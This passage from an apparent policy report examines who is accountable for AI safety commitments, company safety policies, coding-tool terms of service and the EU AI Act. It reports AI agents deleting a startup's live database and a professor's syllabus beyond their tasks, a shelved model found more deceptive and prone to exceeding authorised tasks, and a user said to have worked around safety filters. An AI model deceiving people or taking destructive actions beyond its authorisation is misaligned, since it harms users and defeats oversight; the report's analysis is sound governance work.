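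The ban on unfair practices is another possible route because it doesn't depend on what a company has said, but it requires harm to consumers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that in 2024 Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. On that view, a company that only skipped an audit would not violate the ban until someone was hurt.

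As a vice chair of the task force, Ferguson took part in the meeting that set the December deadlines, and as chair of the FTC he could investigate a company that lied about meeting them. He is well placed to know what the companies promised, but he belongs to an administration that has presented the accord as a success, which may make him slower to announce that a signatory has misled the public. State attorneys general, many of whom have no connection with the accord, can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

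Deception law applies to companies that make claims, so Google takes on a legal risk by promising an audit, while Microsoft and Amazon avoid that risk by not signing. The law also gives the companies that do sign a reason to word their promises vaguely, because regulators can use a promise against them only if it is specific. A careful company lawyer would much prefer "aim to hold a meeting" to "hold a meeting by 31 January".

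### The review framework that outsiders cannot read

In August 2026 the administration and a small group of companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The administration decided not to publish it, so customers have never seen what the companies promised and can't be misled if a company breaks its promise.

The framework came from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, in which he asked AI companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that officials had shortened the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the method for deciding may be classified.

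Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents from sources and other reports. A developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, during which the developer's own employees may have only limited access to it. Officials from several parts of the government, rather than one agency, carry out the review. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one.

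This fault differs from those of the Asilomar Principles. The framework may name every actor, act and deadline precisely, and OpenAI may know exactly what it has agreed to, but outsiders can't tell. A journalist who discovers that a company released a powerful model without a review can't know whether the company broke an agreement, used its right to decline or was never covered. She can't ask the responsible official either, because she doesn't know who that is.

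It is also hard to judge how voluntary the framework is. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market, a move that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls unprecedented. After that, a company may not feel free to refuse a request for access. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised companies to consider allowing for a 30-day access period when planning releases.

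On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories came from across American politics and included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. They argued that the government was acquiring the power to deny or restrict public access to important technology, and that the public had to be able to oversee how officials used that power. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. They also said Congress needed to see the framework because its members were working on laws about the same models.

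The administration has a reasonable case for some secrecy. If it published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government could learn which capabilities worry American officials most. The coalition accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions. But publishing who must submit a model, to which office and by what date would reveal very little about the tests, and outsiders need those details to tell whether anyone has failed to act.

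## The Seoul commitments and company safety policies

AI companies promised to publish their own safety rules two years before the Trump administration chose to keep its review framework private. On 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

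### What the companies promised to publish

The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions, and explain how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

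This duty is far more specific than anything in the Asilomar Principles, because it has a named actor, a required act and a deadline. But each company sets its own thresholds. One company could keep the promise by setting its threshold at a model that helps a chemistry student make a known nerve agent, and another by setting it at a model that replaces a world-leading weapons scientist. Governments could give input on the thresholds only "as appropriate".

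Paragraph VI requires each signatory to develop and keep reviewing its "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping the earlier promises. The governments let each company choose the people, which makes sense, since an outsider would struggle to say whether a research director or a head of security should run the tests.

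A company could perhaps satisfy paragraph VI with an internal memo. In paragraph VII, however, the signatories also promised public transparency about how they carry out the first six paragraphs, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. Naming the committee that can stop a release seems unlikely to meet either exception, so the better reading is that a company should publish who holds these roles.

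In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still showed six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Anyone could therefore see which companies were late and by how much. The commitments set no penalty for lateness, but legislators have since required some developers to publish such policies.

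### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published its framework on time, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said that the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published the card. Google also didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. It had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

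A short model card appeared in mid-April. According to TIME, detailed information on the safety tests took more than a month from the release.

In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI (2025) published the letter. The signatories wrote that Google had released the model "without the transparency required by paragraph VIII" of the Seoul text. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional.

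A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." Google also confirmed that it had not given the British institute access to the model before the release.

Under paragraph VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve nobody, provided it says so. Google could have complied for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March with one sentence, such as "No government has tested this model", but it published no such sentence for weeks.

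Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, and it does not clearly require a company to give a new explanation for each model instead of describing its usual practice once. Google could argue that it kept its word because it eventually published the information. Its decision not to give the British institute early access is easier to defend. The companies committed to external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its dangers, but not to using a government institute for it. Under paragraph I, they agreed only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

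The legislators have the stronger case on the purpose of the promise. Companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and customers and governments need to know about the tests when people start using the model, not five weeks later. Google has a defence based on the wording, but nobody had the authority to rule on it, and neither of the two governments that announced the commitments had taken on the job of judging complaints. A phrase such as "no later than the day of release" would have left much less to argue about.

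### Who decides inside the company

Even with published test results, someone has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and three of the best-known policies give that decision to different people. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still linked to in September 2026; and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google revised its framework in September 2025, extending its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

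| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model has reached a threshold? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, using an assessment by the company's experts | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the evidence | Google DeepMind, using its own evaluations |
| Who can stop a release? | The same two officers. In some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | An internal governance body, which must accept the safety case before general release |
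| Who reviews the decision? | The board and the trust, and sometimes an outside reviewer | A committee of the board. The board can reverse the decision | An internal AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the framework is working |
| Who may change the policy? | The board, on a proposal from the two officers and after consulting the trust | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Google, with no named approving body |

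Anthropic comes closest to what paragraph VI seems to call for. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member designated to implement the policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees outside management. A journalist who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy knows which officer to ask. Google refers to an appropriate governance body, which is less helpful because the journalist would first have to find out which of several internal councils had considered the model.

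However, the Responsible Scaling Officer has a great deal of power, because the same person approves releases, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. The policy also has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree about a model. Anthropic has some safeguards against abuse. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and reports about the officer must go to at least one board member. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but it does not assess whether the company's decisions were wise.

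OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases and also has the most to gain from a successful one. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The board can overrule the chief executive, so its directors have an important role, as they do under the White House accord of 2026. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company allocates responsibility for managing risk.

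Outsiders can still be unsure who does the work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Reorganising staff doesn't necessarily weaken a company's safety work, but if a newspaper and the company can't agree on whether a team exists, the public is unlikely to know who has the responsibilities that paragraph VI told the company to assign.

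### Judging one's own threshold

All three companies decide for themselves whether the models they build have crossed the threshold. Two cases from 2026 suggest that they don't always choose the answer that is convenient for them.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion only the night before. On 1 September it decided that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to use stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,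 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework at the time. OpenAI's new monitoring increased its computing needs by about 20 per cent.

Anthropic's threshold is harder to follow because it concerns the speed of research. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

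In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, which had seen an unredacted version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But METR also concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

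One week before that date, Anthropic had changed the definition. Under version 3.4, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. That reason is fair, and there is no evidence that the company made the change to escape a duty. But outsiders have to take this on trust, because Anthropic wrote and applied the definition itself.

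On 9 November Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market flotation, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The statements can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall pace. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and notes that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to assess the decision.

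Once a model passes this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and omits important information. It must also carry out other plans, such as logging all its critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for sabotage, but it doesn't have to stop development.

### Changing the rules

A company can change its own safety policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The board must approve each change but only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees can't block a change under the policy. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see what changed but may not have time to object first.

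Some of the changes have made the duties lighter. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The same update extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that tight deadlines led to rushed work, which may well be right, but the company that missed the deadline also set the new one. The disclosure counts in its favour, because the breach was small and nobody outside would otherwise have known about it.

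Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer.

### When competitors are less careful

The largest change concerned other companies. Until February 2026, Anthropic had an unconditional commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, notes that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

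The current version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For automated research, the company's own plan includes ambitious security projects and better internal testing. Under the much stricter industry recommendation, a "frontier developer should make a strong argument" that even state-backed thieves, or its own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic is a frontier developer, so this recommendation applies to it too, but "should" does not commit the company to following it. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

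Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. The same risk made it hard to direct a request to "all AI labs" in 2023. Anthropic adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A promise that the company expected to break under pressure would also have been of little use.

In an appendix, Anthropic sets out when it will delay a highly capable model:

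- **If it is clearly in the lead**, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures**, it will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.

Neither condition applies if Anthropic has a close rival that is careless. The appendix contains no promise to delay in that situation, which is probably the most dangerous of the three, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

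OpenAI's clause is narrower. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, links the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

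These clauses make part of a company's duty depend on factors it doesn't control. Suppose that developers A and B each promise to hold back a dangerous model only if the other has strong safeguards. If both have strong safeguards, both promises apply, and each company has a reason to maintain them. If neither does, neither promise applies, and both can release their dangerous models without breaking their word.

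OpenAI's version limits how far safety standards can fall. Two companies with that clause could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, since each would have to stay above the other. But a third company with no policy at all could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

The clauses also make a breach harder to prove. Under the older promise, a critic had to show that Anthropic had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Under the appendix, the critic must also show what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models and their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and an outside critic has even less information than Anthropic does.

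Anthropic requires itself to take extra steps if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must publish its analysis of the competition and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. An independent judge would make a conditional promise much easier to enforce.

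### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

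OpenAI's own testers therefore found that the model fell short, and Jain explained why. It is less clear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made it on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. But the framework mainly tracks dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and a deceptive model is a different kind of problem. Outsiders can't tell from Jain's phrase about company standards which document contains them, what the pass mark was or how far below it the model fell.

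The public can check that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October and that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Both facts are also consistent with OpenAI dropping the older model because it was too expensive to run or because a better one was nearly ready. Jain's account is still believable, since a company gains little by announcing that its new model deceives people. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

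It is harder to know how often the process fails to stop a model it should have stopped. If the chief executive had overruled the testers, customers would probably have learned of it only through a leak. An outside evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could confirm the test results and report whether the people who ran the tests agreed with the decision, without publishing anything a competitor could use.

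### The Paris Call of November 2026

Governments joined the companies in making promises on 9 November 2026, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments.

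The Paris Call's signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The promise on incidents goes further than the one made in Seoul, where companies agreed only "to work toward information sharing". The Paris Call's signatories also include governments, which could help because they could receive the alerts. The Paris Call is weaker on testing, because the companies in Seoul committed to current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming for severe threats, without the qualifier "where appropriate".

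On the whole, the Paris Call assigns less responsibility than the Seoul commitments did. Neither text sets common limits on risk, and the Paris Call has no deadlines. In Seoul, each company agreed to set its own limits, publish them by a fixed date and not release a model that it could not keep within them. A critic can compare a company's conduct with those limits, even if she thinks they are too loose.

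"Where appropriate" also leaves open who decides, as "where applicable and feasible" did at Asilomar. Suppose OpenAI releases a model without any outside testing. It could say that testing was not appropriate, perhaps because the model differed little from the last one, and a critic could not easily show that the company had broken the Paris Call. The critic would have a stronger case under the Seoul commitments, in which OpenAI promised to do external red-teaming and to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all.

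## Terms of service: how companies assign duties to users

An AI company's safety policy covers what the company will do. Its customers' duties are in the terms of service, a contract that most people accept by clicking a button. This contract identifies the user far more exactly than a phrase like the OECD's "AI actors" does, because it binds one particular customer, whose name and payment details the company usually has. But the company writes the contract, and most customers can only accept it or go elsewhere.

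### What nine coding tools require

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 documents that govern nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Two researchers read the documents independently, in the versions online in February 2026, and sorted the clauses by subject:

- who owns what the user puts in and what the tool produces
- who is responsible if the output is wrong or illegal
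- what the company may do with the user's data
- whether the wording anticipates automated use

A single passage could fall under two headings. The researchers counted OpenAI's statement that users "own the Output" as ownership, and its requirement that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" as responsibility. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

All nine companies gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and legal and for what happened when they used it. Under these terms, a programmer who asks for a payment system can sell the code but is responsible if it charges shoppers twice. The experts in the MIT survey placed the main responsibility on someone other than the user.

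The companies differ in how much risk they pass on to users. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform. Anthropic limits its total liability to what the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. That condition works as a sanction, because customers know in advance that they will lose this protection if they switch off a filter.

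Treude also found that companies rarely mention these duties in the product or its instructions. A programmer may see them only once, when opening an account, so a contract can assign a duty to someone who is unaware of it.

### No record that anyone checked

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) followed the references from one contract to the next. They collected 121 items, including 18 policy documents from seven companies and the instructions for four coding agents. One of these references, in GitHub's current terms, sends business users of Copilot to a document that, according to its first line, was deprecated in March 2026.

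One analysis divided a programming job into nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the new code, and compared what the contracts and the instructions require at each step. None of the contracts mentions any of these steps. They make users responsible for "output" in general, whether it is one line of code or a week's work.

Their main finding is that the documentation describes no record that the user did the checking the contract requires. When a programmer submits a review of an agent's proposed change, GitHub's log records the submission, whether she spent an hour reading the change or didn't read it at all. The entry also doesn't show whether she approved the change or only commented on it.

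Cursor offers an optional product that can approve code changes it classifies as low-risk. The customer sets the highest level of risk it may approve. The contract still makes the user responsible for evaluating the code, but an approval looks the same whether a person or the software assessed the change.

Farrag and Saber found that GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate output before using it. They found no such duty in the three documents they searched that apply to organisations with volume licences. A bank may therefore have no explicit duty to check output, even though a hobbyist does, but general law could still require the bank to check.

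These results concern documents, and programmers may check more or less than the documents suggest. Omissions are also hard to prove. Other readers rechecked eight of the study's original claims that the documentation omitted something and refuted five, so someone may still find a record of the user's check.

### An agent that deletes a customer's data

In April 2026, Cursor's agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent was doing a routine task, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the data was later restored. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. His hosting company, Railway, let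 a single command erase the data and its backups without asking for confirmation, and the agent had access tokens that worked outside the test environment.

An invented firm in the same business has 50 programmers. It has accepted Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for business customers, as it stood in early December 2026. The other party is Anysphere, the company that develops Cursor, which is now called Grok Build. One programmer turns on a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking, and the agent deletes the live database.

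| Clause | What it means for the firm |
|---|---|
| 3(b), output | The firm owns the output and is responsible for evaluating the risks of using it |
| 4(a), staff | The firm is responsible for how its programmers use Cursor, and must tell them about the provisions that apply to them |
| 4(d), automatic execution | By turning this on, the firm accepts all the risks, including data loss, and must have safeguards, testing and monitoring in place |
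| 7, warranties | Anysphere promises that Cursor will work substantially as its documentation describes, but not that it will be free of errors |
| 8, claims by outsiders | Anysphere covers claims that its output infringes intellectual property, but not claims over lost data |
| 9(a), lost data | Neither side is liable to the other for it, as far as the law allows |
| 9(b), other losses | Each side's liability is generally limited to what the firm paid in the previous 12 months |
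| 11(b), backups | The firm must keep backups of the data it sends to Cursor |

Anysphere owes very little here beyond labeling the automatic mode clearly and keeping its promise about the documentation. If the documentation stated that the agent always asks before deleting a database, and it deleted one without asking, the firm could claim a breach. If Anysphere then failed to fix the breach within 30 days, the firm could end the contract and get a refund of any unused prepaid fees.

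The firm would struggle to recover the value of the data. If it pays $40 a month for each of its 50 programmers, the limit in clause 9(b) is $24,000 (50 × $40 × 12), but clause 9(a) rules out any compensation for lost data. The limit has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but clause 9(a) doesn't, so even in those cases the firm would have to persuade a court that the law doesn't allow the exclusion. Anthropic, which developed the model, owes the firm nothing under this contract, and Anysphere disclaims warranties for both itself and its model suppliers.

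The firm has nearly all the duties under the contract. The backup duty covers only data that the firm sends to Cursor, which may not include a database at a hosting company. That makes little difference to the firm, because clause 9(a) still applies. The car rental companies that lost their bookings have no rights under the contract, though they may have claims under other laws. If one of them sues Anysphere, and the firm had used Cursor in breach of the contract, the firm must cover Anysphere's losses.

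The programmer is not a party to the contract. Anysphere can suspend her account if she breaks its rules, but it would seek any money from the firm, and what she owes the firm depends on her employment contract. Anysphere requires "monitoring" without specifying who in the firm must do it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, found that writers on AI accountability also often call for human oversight without saying who reviews the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it.

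A freelancer without a business agreement accepts Cursor's *Terms of Service* instead, which are harsher. Businesses are responsible for "evaluating all risks" of the output, but individuals are responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks". Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that in June 2025 Anysphere added the warning that users bear the risks. Anysphere limits its liability to an individual to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. The terms also include no promise that the tool will work as documented.

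In November 2026 an agent running Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms makes users responsible for "all Actions" the service takes. A professor who had accepted those terms would be responsible for the deletion, even though they had asked only for new page numbers.

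"Evaluating" is a duty to check the code before using it, and "bearing all risks" determines who pays if something goes wrong. Anysphere is unlikely to sue a freelancer for failing to test code. In practice, the duty matters when the freelancer asks for compensation and Anysphere replies that testing was the freelancer's job. No one has to impose a penalty, because the loss stays with the freelancer.

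### Long tasks with little supervision

Treude argues that this allocation made sense when the model was "a sophisticated autocomplete". The tool suggested a line, and the programmer read it before accepting it. If she accepted a bad line without reading it, it was reasonable to hold her responsible.

The user's duty to evaluate output fits much less well when an agent works for three hours and runs several hundred commands. In the automatic mode, a command takes effect as soon as the agent produces it, so the programmer cannot evaluate it first. Even if she were watching the screen, nine seconds would give her little time to notice that the agent had moved from the test copy to the live database.

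Companies also treat whatever the agent does as an extension of what the user wanted, no matter how much the agent decided on its own. In the example, nobody asked for the deletion that followed the programmer's request for a repair. Treude suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, carrying it out and putting the result into use. Farrag and Saber see a risk of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

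Cursor's clause on automatic execution partly answers the objection, because it requires safeguards, testing and monitoring rather than reading every line. The firm can arrange these before the agent starts, for example by giving the agent a password that opens only the test copy and by keeping backups with a different company.

The providers' reply is mostly implicit in their contracts. In its terms for schools, Anthropic makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs are appropriate "for Customer's use case", including whether a person should review them. The reasoning seems to be that only the customer knows the setting and can check the result. Anysphere, for example, can't tell which of a firm's databases is live or what a lost booking costs. Anysphere also gives a commercial reason. It says it would not offer the service to individuals without the limits on its liability,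 and a $20 subscription clearly can't cover the losses of a whole business.

This reply is convincing about the customer's setting but much less so about the agent. The provider is better placed to know how often its agent goes beyond its instructions, and it designs the points at which the agent stops to ask. Some providers already build in such stops. GitHub's agent can't merge its own changes into the main code, and Devin, another coding agent, needs the user's approval each time it deploys software through its hosting feature. Farrag and Saber examined 15 mechanisms that hold up work until a check takes place. Users can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass 13 of them.

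A better contract would make the customer responsible for passwords and backups, and the provider responsible for ensuring that the agent asks before deleting stored data, unless the customer has switched that off. Providers are free to offer such a contract. Loyal Agents, which compares AI companies' consumer terms, points out that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties even if the company supplying the model does not. Statutes can also assign duties, as the EU's AI Act does for some deployers.

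### OpenAI's argument in the Raine case

OpenAI has argued in court that a user, Adam Raine, broke its terms. Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help.

OpenAI filed its first direct reply in California Superior Court in November 2025. It blamed Raine's death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reports that OpenAI cited terms requiring users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibiting anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI also argued that Raine intentionally worked around its safety filters and that ChatGPT pointed him to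 sources of support more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

OpenAI is relying on its terms for far more than Anysphere would in the database example. The firm in that example had agreed to carry a commercial risk, but Raine was a minor, and American law usually lets minors cancel their contracts. A breach of the terms also wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had been careless in designing or releasing the model. The terms may even hurt OpenAI on one point, because it is hard to call a use unforeseeable after writing a rule against it. OpenAI's claims about the filters and the repeated referrals don't depend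 on the contract and are probably stronger.

No court is known to have ruled on whether a user's breach of the terms defeats or reduces a claim like this one. OpenAI may find the argument less useful against governments, because a state that sues to enforce its own laws has not agreed to any terms of service. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits in October 2026 accusing the company of various illegal activities.

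## The EU AI Act: duties assigned by role

A company that sells AI can use its terms of service to leave most duties with its customers. In the European Union, the AI Act also divides duties between them. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding whom to hire. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their products.

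Most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other listed purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Naming the actor

Many of the Act's requirements are worded like the Asilomar Principles, without naming who must act. Article 15, for instance, begins "High-risk AI systems shall be designed and developed" and calls for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But under one sentence in Article 16, the provider must ensure that its high-risk systems meet this requirement and the others in the same part of the Act, which fill several pages.

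The amended AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A firm that pays a contractor to write all the code is therefore still the provider. Customers can usually identify the provider from the label.

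The EU AI Act lists separate duties for each role, whereas the OECD puts nearly everyone who works on a system into one category, "AI actors".

| Role | Who it is | Main duties | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Whoever markets the system, or puts it into service, under its own name | Manage risks, test and document the system, assess whether it complies, register it and correct faults | 16 |
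| Authorised representative | A person or firm in the EU that a provider elsewhere appoints in writing | Check and keep the provider's documents, answer the authorities, and resign if the provider breaks the rules | 22 |
| Importer | A person or firm in the EU that first markets a foreign provider's system there | Check that the provider has assessed and documented the system, and refuse to sell it otherwise | 23 |
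| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who sells the system on | Check the conformity mark and instructions, and stop selling a system that doesn't comply | 24 |
| Deployer | An organisation or professional using the system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | 26 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Whoever markets the model under its own name | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data | 53 |
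| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The same, for the most advanced models | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | 55 |

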